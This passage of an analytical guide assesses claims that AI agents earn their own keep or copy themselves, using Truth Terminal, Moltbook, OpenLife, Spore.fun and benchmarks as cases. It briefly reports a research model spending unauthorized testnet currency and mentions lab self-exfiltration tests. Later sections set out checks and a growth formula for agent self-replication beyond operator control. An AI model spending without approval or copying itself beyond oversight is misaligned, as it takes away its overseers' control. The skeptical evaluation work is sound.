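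Whether the bot was a millionaire depended on the date. It held about 1.93 million GOAT, worth a million dollars on 20 October at 52 cents each. The next day the price fell as low as 21 cents, making those coins worth about $405,000. According to Walker, the bot's holdings later passed $66 million at their peak in early 2025. Meanwhile, a popular post on X had spread the figure of $150 million, which was roughly the value of all GOAT in existence, of which the bot owned about 0.2%.

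An accurate headline would have been something like "Traders give a fortune in joke coins to an artist's chatbot". On the scale used for Automaton, the earning was assisted at most, and only if gifts count as income. Ayrey told reporters much of this himself, so he was hardly concealing it. Headlines still used the word "autonomous" even though he had described approving the posts.

### How many people were behind Moltbook?

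Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a forum where only AI agents were supposed to post. Within days, people were sharing screenshots of agents founding a religion, discussing their own consciousness and writing manifestos against humanity. The security company Wiz then found that the site had left its database open. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the 1.5 million registered agents belonged to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each. Anyone could register any number of agents, and the site didn't check whether a poster was an AI. Fortune (2026) repeated Wiz's conclusion that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots".

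The ownership figures show that Moltbook never had 1.5 million independent participants, but they don't show that people wrote the posts. Someone with 88 agents is unlikely to write for all of them by hand, so the ratio may even be a sign of heavy automation. Most of the accounts may have done nothing. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) counted 55,932 agents that posted in the first two weeks, under 4% of the number registered.

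The missing check matters more for the famous screenshots, because a person could have written any one of them. Li cites Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who found that several of the most popular either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that didn't exist on the site. Researchers have the same problem with the data as a whole. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), a study of how Moltbook accounts talk about identity, acknowledges that it didn't verify that all the accounts were non-human.

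Moltbook also influenced what the agents wrote. Most of them ran on OpenClaw, which wakes at set intervals to work through a list of chores. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) explains that agents downloaded a file of instructions from Moltbook each time they woke and followed it step by step. When the site changed a step or a limit, behaviour across the network changed immediately. But general advice such as "stay on topic" had little effect until it became a step in the file.

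Many agents on Moltbook wrote fondly about "my human". Li found the phrase in the site's own instructions, which suggested sharing "something you helped your human with today". Readers who haven't seen those instructions could easily take the phrase for a culture developing among the agents. Even if the starting prompt contains nothing suspicious, it may direct the agent to a page that does, so the assessor needs a copy of that page as it was on the day the agent ran.

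### What timing can reveal

Li tried to separate posts that people had prompted from posts that agents had started by themselves, using only the times at which they appeared. An agent that wakes on a schedule should post at fairly even intervals, while a person who tells it to post now will disturb the pattern. Li measured the unevenness with the coefficient of variation:

$$\text{CoV} = \frac{\text{standard deviation of the gaps between posts}}{\text{average gap}}$$

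Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours have a coefficient of variation (CoV) of about 0.18. Gaps of 12 minutes, 18 minutes, 11 hours and 4.5 hours also average 4 hours, but their CoV is about 1.1. Li treated agents with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as influenced by humans.

The method classified 15.3% of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced. The other 29.9% fell in between. The method left out the 82% of posting agents that had posted fewer than five times, so the agents it classified as human-influenced are just under a tenth of all the agents that posted.

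Li also looked for the first agent to post about each of six themes that had drawn attention outside the site, and found that none was clearly autonomous. The consciousness posts, the religion and the cryptocurrency promotion began with agents that posted at irregular intervals. This finding is weaker than it sounds, because Li could classify only four of the six first posters by timing, and few agents on the site counted as autonomous at all. Four agents picked at random would include no autonomous ones about 51% of the time.

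#### Whether irregular means human

The method's main problem is that Li couldn't check its classifications directly, because nobody knows which posts people really prompted. Li instead used a shutdown as an indirect check. After the security breach, Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours, and every agent's login stopped working. In the first six hours after it reopened, 87.7% of the agents that posted were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that agents with people actively running them came back first.

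But elsewhere in the paper, Li explains a rise in regular posters after the restart by saying that scheduled agents needed no reconfiguration and resumed before people did. The shutdown can't confirm the method if either order of return would count as a success. The 87.7% may also have a simpler explanation. An agent that posts exactly every four hours, except for one 44-hour gap, has a CoV of about 1.5 over ten normal gaps and the long one. That is well into the human range, although no person did anything. Agents that posted both before and after the shutdown will look irregular because of that gap alone, unless the calculation leaves it out.

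Zerhoudi and colleagues give more direct grounds for doubt. They examined the 100 most active agents that were still posting near the end of a 40-day period and found that 99 had irregular timing, though these were plainly automated. One had performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, far faster than anyone can type. The result shows that scripts can produce irregular timing by sending a burst of messages and then stopping. It doesn't directly contradict Li's percentages, because the researchers counted comments as well as posts, used a lower threshold of 0.7 and looked only at the busiest accounts.

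Researchers disagree on what schedule to look for. Li expected gaps of four hours or more, whereas *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) looks for posts clustered around OpenClaw's 30-minute default. Moltbook changed its instruction files six times during the 40 days that Zerhoudi and colleagues studied, so an agent that obeyed every change could look erratic over the whole period.

Timing is still useful for finding some kinds of automation. Four accounts produced 32% of the comments in Li's first dataset, nearly all on one day. When two or more of them commented on the same post, the median gap was 12 seconds, which strongly suggests a shared script. But somebody presumably wrote and started the script, and a scheduled agent can also publish text that its owner wrote. Very even gaps are therefore decent evidence that software sent the posts, but an assessor can infer very little from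 uneven gaps about who was responsible. An assessor who has the operator's logs doesn't need to guess from timing.

### When someone chooses the winners afterwards

A log can be complete and honest and still mislead if somebody picked it from hundreds of others. Suppose the 1,000 coin-flipping agents from the earlier example, each starting with $10, bet everything once a week for seven weeks. The expected number that double their money every time is

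$$1000 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^7 \approx 7.8$$

About eight agents have $1,280 each. Their owners can show seven profitable weeks in a row, real payments, and logs with no human interventions.

This can happen without anyone cheating. The owners of the 992 failures have little reason to post about them, so the public mostly sees the eight winners. The best remedy is to choose the agents first and then track their results. If the eight winners have only been lucky, about four of them will lose everything in the week after an assessor picks them. An agent with a real method should do better than that, and its owner loses nothing by agreeing to the test.

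People also select single outputs, as they did with Truth Terminal. If one draft in 20 is very good, a person who reads 20 drafts has a 64% chance of finding at least one. Readers who see only that draft will overestimate the model. On a busy site, the readers themselves select posts by sharing them. Moltbook received nearly 43,000 posts on 31 January, according to Li. If only one post in 10,000 read like a plot against humanity, there would have been about four that day, and people would have shared those.

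Fifty posts picked by a random number generator will give a fairer idea of what the agents were doing than the 50 most popular posts.

### How much a report should change one's mind

People often treat an announcement as either proof or rubbish. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, allows for something in between. It is easiest to use with odds:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence if the claim is true})}{P(\text{evidence if the claim is false})}$$

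Before hearing anything specific, an assessor might give a 1% chance, or odds of 1 to 99, to the claim that an agent has supported itself for three months with no human help. If an excited post about it is five times more likely when the claim is true than when it is false, seeing the post raises the odds to 5 to 99, a probability of about 5%. The assessor should then be more interested in the claim, though it is still probably false.

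Better evidence has a much larger effect. The factors here are invented, but their relative sizes seem reasonable.

| Evidence, added in order | Times likelier if the claim is true | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 1% |
| The announcement | 5 | 5% |
| Complete logs that match outside bills and login records | 20 | 50% |
| An independent rerun with the same result | 20 | 95% |

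The logs have a high factor because they would be hard to produce if the claim were false. An announcement is easy to produce whether or not the claim is true, and a factor of five may be too high if the person making it is selling a coin.

Multiplying works only when each item adds new evidence. If three news sites repeat the same post without checking it, a reader who counts each as a separate factor of five will raise the claim's probability from 1% to 56%, when it should be about 5%. The Truth Terminal story spread partly through this kind of repetition.

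A lack of logs should usually lower the estimate only slightly. For example, if 70% of honest projects and 95% of mistaken or dishonest ones don't publish full logs, then a lack of logs lowers the 5% estimate only to about 4%. A refusal to share logs counts for more if the operator clearly has them and could remove anything private.

Traders overreacted when Truth Terminal misspelled "groups" on 20 October 2024. Many followers decided that a human must be writing the posts, and GOAT's price fell by nearly 60%, reducing its total value by more than $150 million. But language models do make spelling mistakes, and The Defiant reports Ayrey's explanation that this one's spelling got worse the longer it read X. Even if a human were twice as likely as the model to make such a mistake, someone who had put the chance of a human author at 10% should have raised it to only about 18%.

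The starting probability has to depend on the claim. One percent may be fair for a claim that an agent supported itself for three months without help, but it would be much too low for a claim that an agent copied an open-weight model to a server its operator had already rented. Models did that repeatedly in the laboratory in 2025, so a decent log should be enough to make the claim believable.

### A human start doesn't make every later step human

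A person's involvement is not enough reason to dismiss an impressive result entirely. Palisade's agents began with a human prompt, and so did those in the component tests. If a human prompt disqualified a result, no laboratory could demonstrate a dangerous capability. The assessor should find out how much the prompt specified. Palisade's prompt gave the goal and the target, but the agents had to find the weakness and a way to move the files.

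An agent can also go beyond what anyone asked. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol AI Model Spent Unauthorized ETH to Deploy Smart Contract* (Ishtiaque, 2026) reports a disclosure by OpenAI about an internal research model. To finish deploying a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, the model used currency from someone else's wallet without permission. The wallet was on a test network, where developers try out software with coins that have no real value. People presumably set the model to work, but the reason for concern is that nobody had approved the payment.

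Truth Terminal deserves some credit on the same grounds. International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding* describes how, in July 2024, the bot answered Andreessen's offer by requesting a computer, money for further training and a financial reserve. The bot also described a plan to launch a token. Lazar calls Ayrey the bot's proxy, someone who acts for it after consulting it. The bot was not autonomous, and Ayrey chose which posts to publish, but the model wrote posts that persuaded strangers to send it a great deal of money, which was remarkable for a chatbot in 2024.

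On Moltbook, Li tried to measure how quickly a person's influence fades once agents start replying to each other. In threads started by human-influenced agents, the opening posts averaged 119 words and the second level of replies averaged 16. In threads started by autonomous agents, the average fell from 67 to 38. Li interprets the steeper fall as human influence wearing off. That is possible, but the analysis covers only 267 threads, and length is a crude measure of influence because a short reply can still be shaped entirely by the first post.

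An assessor who has a complete log and a saved copy of the agent's state can test how much a human message mattered. The assessor restores the agent to the point just before the message, leaves the message out and lets the agent continue, ideally ten times or more. If the agent usually reaches the same result, the message probably made little difference. If it usually gets stuck, the person contributed something essential, even if the message was short.

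## Checking a claim that an agent pays for itself

An agent pays for itself if, over a stated period, customers with no connection to the project pay it at least as much as it costs to run, and its operator puts in no more money. *Self-Sovereign Agent* sets a similar condition, but its list of costs leaves out the operator's time. The assessor should fix the period before looking at the figures, because small agents tend to earn irregularly. An agent that costs $15 a day and gets one $50 job in three months makes a profit on the day of the job but loses about $1,300 over the three months.

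### Money that isn't revenue

Starting money, later top-ups, grants and gifts all add to an agent's wallet, but they aren't revenue, because nobody bought anything. In spring 2025, four agents in AI Village, a public experiment whose viewers could chat with the agents, raised $2,000 for charity. That was a decent fundraising result, but the money was donated, so it doesn't count as revenue.

Purchases by the operator, or by the operator's friends and colleagues, only move money around within the project. Purchases by fans are harder to classify. A novelist's fans count as customers, but an agent's fans often buy because they want the experiment to continue, and some agents ask for money on those grounds. *I'm an AI Agent With a $600 Budget* (sami openlife, 2026), a post published under an agent's name, ends with a wallet address and the line "Every cent extends my runway." This income depends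 on the agent being a curiosity, which it won't be once such agents are common. The assessor should therefore list fan purchases separately and leave them out of the total.

A rise in a token's price isn't revenue until the agent sells the token, because the agent can't pay a server bill with unrealised gains. Selling a large holding of an obscure coin also pushes its price down. Truth Terminal's coins lost more than half their value in a day. A trading agent has no customers, so its nearest equivalent to revenue is its realised profit across every account, after losses and fees.

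### Costs that somebody else pays

Operators usually remember the costs that come out of the agent's wallet and forget the rest. They may be paying for the server with a personal credit card, or a cloud company may have given the project free credits, which will run out. Sigil Wen, for example, paid for the automatons' server credits.

An agent can also be expensive to run when it has nothing to do. In one trial, the software woke an agent every five minutes, and the agent spent most of its daily budget waking up, finding no work and going back to sleep.

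The operator's time is the most disputed item. A hobbyist who enjoys the work may not want to be paid for it, but an agent that needs ten hours of free labour a month would stop if its operator lost interest. A fair ledger shows the result with and without the cost of those hours.

### An agent that "made $1,000"

Suppose an operator announces that an agent made $1,000 in its first 30 days. All the figures in this ledger are invented.

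| Item | As announced | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Sales to strangers | $180 | $180 |
| Sales to friends and fans | $220 | – |
| Donations | $150 | – |
| Grant | $250 | – |
| Rise in value of unsold tokens | $200 | – |
| **Total income** | **$1,000** | **$180** |
| Model calls paid from the wallet | $240 | $240 |
| Payment fees | $60 | $60 |
| Server, on the operator's card | – | $60 |
| Model calls covered by free credits | – | $180 |
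| Operator's time, 10 hours at $24 | – | $240 |
| **Total costs** | **$300** | **$780** |
| **Result** | **$700 profit** | **$600 loss** |

Excluding the cost of the operator's time, the loss is $360. Every payment in the first column may be real, and the operator may sincerely believe the agent is profitable.

The correction also changes the agent's runway, which is how long its money will last:

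$$\text{runway} = \frac{\text{money it can spend}}{\text{costs per day} - \text{revenue per day}}$$

On the announced figures, the agent takes in more than it spends, so it never runs out of money. The corrected figures give a different result. Suppose the agent started with $400. It has since received $800 in cash, including gifts, and paid out $300, so it now has $900. Gifts don't count as revenue, but the agent can still spend them. Its revenue is $6 a day and its full costs, excluding the operator's time, are $18 a day. It therefore loses $12 a day and has 75 days left. If it had to hire someone to do the operator's work, it would have 45 days.

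But while the operator pays for the server and the free credits last, the wallet loses only $4 a day and would take 225 days to run out. An agent can therefore look healthy for months while losing money.

A figure for how long an agent's money will last is of little use without the balance used to calculate it. *I Helped Build an AI That Can Die*, a guest post credited to Claude on a Buddhist website, describes a trading agent with exactly 15.9 days to live. The post replaces the balance and the daily rent with rows of x's, so readers can't check the figure.

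### What a blockchain record can settle

Many of these agents take payment in cryptocurrency, so part of their financial record is public. This record shows how much money moved, when, and between which wallets. It can also show that several wallets got their money from the same source.

A wallet's transaction record doesn't show who ordered a payment, because the wallet's signature looks the same whether a person or a program produced it. The record also leaves out the customer's name, the reason for the purchase and any bill paid by card.

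Suppose an operator sends $200 to a second wallet and uses it to buy 200 reports from the agent at $1 each, and the agent then sends the $200 back to the operator. The agent appears to have made 200 sales, but anyone who traces the transfers can see that the money started and ended with the operator. If the operator instead gives a friend $200 in cash and the friend buys the reports with coins from an exchange, the blockchain shows only purchases from a seemingly unrelated wallet.

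Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce*, searched for such circles in 136.7 million payments made with x402, the standard that lets one program pay another. The payments took place on a blockchain called Base between September 2025 and June 2026. The researchers grouped wallets mainly by who had first funded them and then checked whether money left the group:

- In 21% of payments, a wallet paid itself or the money stayed in a completely closed group.
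- Another 64% went between linked wallets in groups that weren't completely closed.
- The other 15% reached a wallet outside any group that the researchers could link to the payer.

The middle category isn't necessarily fraud, because a company that manages its customers' wallets may fund thousands of them from one account, which looks much the same from outside. But those payments still aren't evidence of sales to strangers.

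The first category made up 54% of the $44.1 million total by value. The researchers could trace only $187,861 of the remaining $20.3 million to a service in the main x402 catalogue. Real demand lies somewhere between those two amounts, which differ by a factor of more than 100.

Payment counts are an especially poor measure because they are cheap to inflate. The intermediaries that relay x402 payments also cover the network fees. Ling and colleagues estimate that reproducing the entire count would cost about $355,583 in fees, or a quarter of a cent per payment. The usual signs of faked trading, such as small, identical payments at all hours, don't help much because genuine agents also pay this way.

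Other counts of agent payments have similar problems. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) examined a narrower set of 432,913 x402 payments on Base, totaling $130,171, and found that most of the money moved in circular transfers on a single day. Bitquery, a blockchain data company, looked at several blockchains and found that nine-tenths of the money was unrelated to agents. Most of it came from people moving their own coins from one blockchain to another.

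An assessor who sees 10,000 payments to an agent's wallet should find out where the payers got their money and where the agent's income went. If the money came from the operator and went back to the operator, the claim fails. Otherwise, the assessor still has to ask some of the customers what they bought and whether they know the operator.

### The six agents with $600

In 2026, a story spread that a Japanese team had given six AI agents $600 each and left them to run on their own. Five had supposedly run out of money and shut down, while the sixth, Sami, was still supporting itself five months later. Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* took the story from a single thread on X and sensibly advised readers to treat the details with caution until they saw the primary source.

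The team's own paper, *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026), describes six agents that started work in the spring, each supposed to support itself. The starting balance was $600, as claimed, but none of the six earned enough to keep going before the money ran out. From 9 May, the researchers kept them running with an allowance of $15 a day, which they call a basic income. Sami didn't outlast the others by earning more. All six depended on the allowance in mid-June, when the paper's account ends, though some of the others may have stopped since.

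The researchers also stayed involved. They created the agents' accounts, repaired failures and added features that the agents requested. They removed a standard instruction in OpenClaw, the program that ran the agents, telling agents not to pursue self-preservation or acquire resources. The paper discloses all of this and doesn't claim that the agents supported themselves.

The headline was right that Sami was still running. *The Agent in the Paper Is Not Me* (samiopenlife, 2026), an August post on Sami's blog, advertises three volumes of essays at $5 each. Sami had also tried most of the kinds of work that Enterprise DNA lists, but they hadn't paid.

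#### What Sami earned

Sami's posts give an unusually detailed record of failure. After four days, Sami had submitted four pieces of code for rewards worth up to $375, but the page offering the rewards then disappeared. It had bid on four jobs, each with 16 to 29 competing bids, and its articles had drawn 35 views in total. The post gives Sami's break-even income as $24 a day, but that is roughly its remaining $540 divided by the 23 days left, which is what it could afford to spend each day. To break even, it needed to earn enough to cover its daily costs of $12 to $15.

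*Week 1* (sami openlife, 2026) reports a balance of $499, no income and a ban from GitHub. In the second week, a client paid $50 for a bot. In mid-June, a stranger paid $5 for a book of Sami's essays. Masumori and colleagues call this the first income any of the agents earned on its own, outside tasks the team had assigned.

That wording suggests the $50 job came through the team, although neither the paper nor the posts name the client. An assessor should leave out the $50 until someone identifies the client. The same caution applies to any wages from Their Inc., which offered Sami a job in its first week, because Masumori is affiliated with that company.

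The book sale counts, though the buyer may have been a fan rather than someone who wanted the essays. Five dollars covers eight hours of Sami's $15-a-day allowance, so Sami would have to sell three books a day to cover it, before fees. Sami's earning is "assisted" on the scale used for Automaton.

#### An agent's own accounts

Sami's spending is harder to establish than its income. *What $15 a Day Buys You* (samiopenlife) reports a total of $870 after 58 days. *The Paper Got Rejected. Here Is What It Cost* (samiopenlife) reports about $2,370 after 75 days, and *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned* (samiopenlife) reports the same total four days later.

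The first total equals 58 days at $15 a day and the last equals 79 days at $30 a day, so both appear to be a daily budget multiplied by the agent's age rather than sums of actual bills. Under the terms described in the paper, $600 plus $15 a day from 9 May comes to about $1,100 by day 79, unless the team raised the allowance. These figures could disagree without anyone being dishonest. But multiplying the current budget by the agent's age doesn't track spending, and only the model companies' invoices would show what was actually spent.

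The claim of self-employment fails whichever cost total is right. Even if the $50 counts as revenue, it covers only between 2% and 6% of Sami's costs.

### Other operators' figures

The most careful of the other diaries comes from an operator in Poland, who describes the trial in a funding application on Manifund. In August 2026, the operator gave an agent a server, 21.5 USDC (about $21.50) and instructions to pay for itself. A month later the wallet held 22.61 USDC. The operator read that balance from the blockchain after finding an error in their spreadsheet.

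The public wallet alone shows a small profit, but the operator was paying an estimated $10 a day for the server. The agent earned $1.11 against costs of around $300. The application puts the shortfall at about 125 times the agent's earnings, but its own figures give about 270 times.

The agent was fairly competent. It submitted work for 50 bounties (rewards for completing a posted task) and had none rejected. It came first twice, once against 128 people. The application doesn't explain why two first places earned so little. All of the $1.11 came from bounties, and the agent never sold anything.

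The operator is asking for $8,000 to continue the trial for six months, including $2,500 for their own time. That money, if it arrives, will be a grant and shouldn't be counted as the agent's revenue. The operator also concedes in the application that one agent run by one person can't show whether agents in general are unable to earn a living or this agent isn't good enough.

Shorter diaries are less informative. Operation Talon's *Day 9* reports the first sale by an agent with a $200 budget, made while its operator was asleep. The sale is evidence that the shop works unattended, but it is little evidence that the shop covers its costs. *I deployed an AI agent to chase a $5,000 bounty* (2026) reports that the agent spent 194 credits and earned nothing.

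These accounts don't give a fair success rate for hobby agents. Some operators publish a failure because it makes a good story, and others may hide a success for the reason Wen gave. The accounts do show that an agent can stay busy for weeks, and even do good work, while earning almost nothing.

### Can agents do work that people pay for?

Controlled tests of earning ability look much more encouraging. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 240 real freelance projects, such as designing a product, animating an advertisement or drawing a floor plan. Human professionals had already completed each one, taking a median of 11.5 hours and charging an average of about $633. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and people judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's.

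| Date | Best agent | Acceptable projects |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July result comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and the November one from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The rise is very large for 13 months, but it came partly from better conditions as well as better models. In July, each agent had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised its work.

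The scores allow a rough check on whether the work would pay. The July tests allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 on a project. If its successes were spread evenly over cheap and expensive projects, an average attempt would have earned 15.8% of $633, or $100, which is less than the spending limit. At 41.3%, an average attempt by Fable 5.2 would earn about $261, so it could now cover its model bills if it needs no more than $150 a project and always has another job waiting. The even spread is a fairly reasonable assumption, since the Center for AI Safety found that agents did no worse on projects that took people longer.

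An assessor should also ask who judged the work. The Center for AI Safety tried using an AI judge, which passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed only 6.3%. For one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. A paying client would probably have opened the model file and noticed the difference.

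The benchmark also reports "dollars earned", which adds up what human freelancers charged for the projects that an agent completed. No client pays the agent. The whole set is worth $143,991, so an agent that completed 41.3% of it by value would have "earned" about $59,000.

#### Running a shop

Shop trials test agents on a longer job, managing stock, prices and cash over weeks. In Vending-Bench, a simulation built by the AI safety company Andon Labs, an agent runs a vending machine for simulated customers and tries to finish with as much money as possible.

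Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a real shop that the company set up with Andon Labs in its San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it under the nickname Claudius. The agent made no profit in its first month. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, it said it would keep the request in mind instead of accepting the offer.

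For the second phase, the company made several changes to the set-up, including adding an AI chief executive, and opened shops in New York and London. According to Anthropic, when the business expanded, it still couldn't reliably make a profit on even its most popular items. These trials used old models, so they are better evidence of how a shopkeeping agent can fail than of what a current model would earn.

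*AI systems acting as agents successfully complete real financial transactions among themselves* (Roya News, April 2026) reports on a newer trial, Anthropic's Project Deal, in which agents bargained with each other to buy and sell goods for 69 employees. The goods and payments were real, but the customers were Anthropic's own employees, and the company gave each of them a $100 budget.

### Finding customers and getting paid

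The benchmark scores and the diaries don't contradict each other, because the Remote Labor Index gives agents work that clients have already commissioned. Mazeika and colleagues also excluded projects that required dealing with people, because such projects are hard to test fairly.

Outside a benchmark, many agents compete for very few buyers. The Manifund operator found a marketplace with 290 agents offering services and no contracts in its history. In August, the x402 registry had 15,155 listings and about $32,000 of sales in 30 days, 68% of it from one gift-card service.

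Sami's bids were each worth about $30 and had roughly 20 rivals. Suppose an agent wins one bid in 20 and then does acceptable work 41% of the time. It earns an average of about 62 cents a bid, so it must make about 24 bids a day to cover $15 of costs. Even if its work were always acceptable, it would need ten bids a day, and there may not be ten suitable jobs. The Remote Labor Index measures only how often the work is acceptable, but doubling the agent's chance of winning a bid would help as much as doubling that rate.

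An agent that finds a customer also needs an account through which to serve them. *I Have 12 Accounts and None of Them Are Mine* (sami openlife) reports that Masumori opened all of Sami's accounts, solved the CAPTCHAs and gave his own email address for password recovery. In an early post, Sami says it had no bank account or identity document and couldn't join freelance sites under its own name. Faking documents to pass an identity check, as RepliBench asked models to do in a simulation, would be fraud, and an account opened that way may not last.

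Accounts opened by a person may not last either. Besides the GitHub ban, Sami lost its accounts on two publishing sites, apparently without explanation. An agent that loses its account has to start again without the reviews and returning clients that a human freelancer builds up over years. An agent that failed on six projects in ten would also get bad reviews.

Payment can fail after the work is done, as it did when the page offering Sami's $375 disappeared. A crypto wallet lets an agent receive money without a bank, but only from customers willing to pay that way. If the money goes through a person's account, that person can keep it, so the assessor should check whether the agent's earnings pay its bills.

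Masumori and colleagues observed that models good at solving the problems they are given are much worse at finding the problems they need to solve to keep running. Their agents used models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which are well behind Fable 5.2, and a stronger model may also be better at finding customers. In a fair test, a stronger model would start with a fixed balance, no famous name and no introductions, and the testers would publish every bill.

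## Checking a claim that an agent copies itself

An agent with money to spare can rent a second server and start a copy of itself there. That is less remarkable than it sounds, because ordinary software makes copies all the time. A web shop's hosting service may start extra copies of the shop's program on a busy morning and delete them by evening. Self-copying becomes interesting when the copy can manage without the people and machines behind the original. Four checks, in this order, show how far it can:

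1. What did the agent copy: its settings, its harness or its weights?
2. Who owns the new machine and accounts?
3. Does the copy keep working after someone switches off the parent and cancels the operator's keys?
4. Can the copy make another copy under the same conditions?

File sizes usually show whether the agent copied its model weights or only its harness, since the weights are much larger. If there is doubt, the assessor can block the new machine's connection to outside model companies. The copy will then keep answering only if it includes the weights.

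The assessor also has to decide what counts as one copy. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026), a mathematical study of agent populations, counts only active systems that can help add more. A rented machine or a running process doesn't count by itself, and a controller and its helpers count together as one system. By that rule, Fortune Cat and its 371 short-lived children look more like one agent than 372.

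To check ownership, the assessor needs the name on each bill and a list of everyone who can log in. A separate wallet for the copy doesn't establish ownership, because the developer may still take a share of the income, as *Self-Sovereign Agent* expects.

The operator's word isn't enough either. Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* points out that developers who have seen a password can't prove they have forgotten it. It proposes a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's owner can't read or alter while it runs. The sealed hardware creates the passwords itself and certifies which program it is running. This is good evidence against secret meddling, but it doesn't make the agent independent. In the Nous Research demonstration, an outside service still supplied the model, and the developers could switch off the machine.

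The third check is an experiment to see whether the copy keeps running after someone removes the parent agent and the operator's keys, cards and top-ups. The experiment has to last longer than the copy's starting money would, because until then the copy may only be spending that money.

A surviving copy then has to do everything the original agent did, again without help. A single copy made by a copy is therefore better evidence of self-replication than a dozen copies made by the original.

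### Spore.fun

Spore.fun was a public attempt to breed AI agents. Marvin Tong and the team at Phala Network, which rents out servers with sealed hardware, launched it on 25 December 2024. Agents had to make money and breed, or be deleted. For *Spore in the Wild* (2025), Hu and Rong followed the project for four months. They collected 17,214 posts by the founding agent, traced transactions on the Solana blockchain and interviewed two of the developers.

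Each agent began by issuing its own joke cryptocurrency. When the coin's total value reached $500,000, the program automatically created a wallet for a child, issued a coin for it and copied the parent's "genetic template". An agent whose coin missed the target in the time allowed, for example 14 days, had to delete itself. 0xjs, who described the project for the crypto press in its first week, adds that the parent paid for the next generation by selling some of its coins, and that each child gave 5% of its coins to the parent. Whether an agent replicated therefore depended on the price traders set for its coin, and the agent didn't have to sell anyone a service.

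The template contained settings, such as how often to post and how to phrase prompts, and the design called for random changes in each child. All the agents used the same language model. The first two children, Adam and Eve, had identical templates and differed only in their memories of what people had said to them online. When a developer proposed adding "community DNA" to their offspring, Adam posted that it wanted no "human-interaction features" in its children, while Eve welcomed the idea. Hu and Rong attribute the different responses to the agents' memories and to chance in the model's output, and they reject the idea that either agent had an intention. A person, Tong, then made the difference into policy by writing a memo that set different breeding rules for the two lines.

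By the first check, Spore.fun copied settings into new instances of a standard harness. Its claim to independence is weakest on ownership. The children had their own wallets, and sealed hardware protected the keys, but they rented that hardware from Phala, their developer. The developers kept a kill switch that could terminate any agent. X, where the agents found their audience, could also suspend their accounts. Hu and Rong don't report any trial in which the developers withdrew.

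The project did better on the fourth check because some of the copies made further copies. Two children appeared in the second generation, six in the third, four in the fourth and one in the fifth. By 18 May 2025 all 13 descendants were dead and only the founder remained. 0xjs valued its coins at $40 million in the first week, but by that date they were worth $1.1 million. A year later FXEmpire valued them at about $149,000, less than a third of what the project required for breeding.

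The line of agents would probably have ended much sooner without the developers. Snipers (traders and bots that buy up a new coin the moment it appears) ruined the first launches. The developers wrote a patch that spread the money over seven candidate coins and kept the one that snipers had affected least, and later another that abandoned any launch with suspicious buying. Phala still advertises that the agents "evolve without human intervention", which these patches contradict.

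Hu and Rong conclude that five generations didn't demonstrate open-ended evolution, the continual appearance of new forms that the project was meant to explore. They say the breeding rule worked as designed, but they call the agents' independence provisional as long as platforms and developers can shut them down. They also ask whether agents that need constant rescue are evolving in the wild or in a "digital terrarium". Spore.fun's copying was assisted, on the scale used for Automaton.

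### A child with its parent's money

An automaton's child also has its own wallet, which gives it some independence from its parent, but it still depends on Conway, whose servers both normally use. If the child received $50 and spent as much each day as the automaton in the 14-day run, it would last nearly 18 days without earning anything. A video of it still running after a week would show only that it hadn't run out of money.

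A simulation shows that inherited money can look convincing. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (Dogariu and Pouwelse, 2026) describes a fleet of rented servers that share freely licensed videos and buy more servers. Every twelve hours, each server uses fixed rules, not a language model, to decide whether to extend its lease, start a child server or, when its lease has almost run out, send its remaining money to another server.

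In one run, the first server started with €10,000 and the fleet earned nothing. The fleet grew to 33 servers within 25 days. None died until day 49, and all were dead by day 153. A visitor on day 40 would have found about 33 working servers that had bought and set up one another, with no income. At €98 per server per month, €10,000 pays for about 102 server-months, and copying only divides them among more machines.

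In another run, simulated income kept roughly 40 to 80 servers running for most of 510 days. Dogariu and Pouwelse set that income at ten times the rent, partly because their simulated payment network lost about half of all transfers. The run is good evidence that the copying mechanism works, but it doesn't show that such a fleet could earn enough to cover its rent. The prototype would also fail the third check, because each server looks for new code in the developers' repository every minute, which gives whoever controls that account control of the fleet.

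### When copies become a growing population

Suppose an agent nets $r$ dollars a day after all its running costs, a copy costs $c$ dollars, and the agent has a chance $d$ of failing on any given day. It lasts $1/d$ days on average and collects $r/d$ dollars in that time, so

$$\text{expected offspring} = \frac{r}{c \times d}$$

The population tends to grow if the result is above one, but if the result is below one, each generation is smaller than the last and it dies out.

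An agent that nets $2 a day and has a 5% daily chance of failure lasts 20 days and collects $40 on average. If a copy costs $50, that is enough for 0.8 of a copy, and a hundred such agents would have about 11 descendants in the tenth generation. At $3 a day, each agent would collect $60 on average, enough for 1.2 copies, and the tenth generation would number about 620. If defenders then doubled the daily chance of failure to 10%, each agent would collect enough for only 0.6 of a copy, and the line would die out.

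The formula makes several assumptions, most of them generous to the agent:

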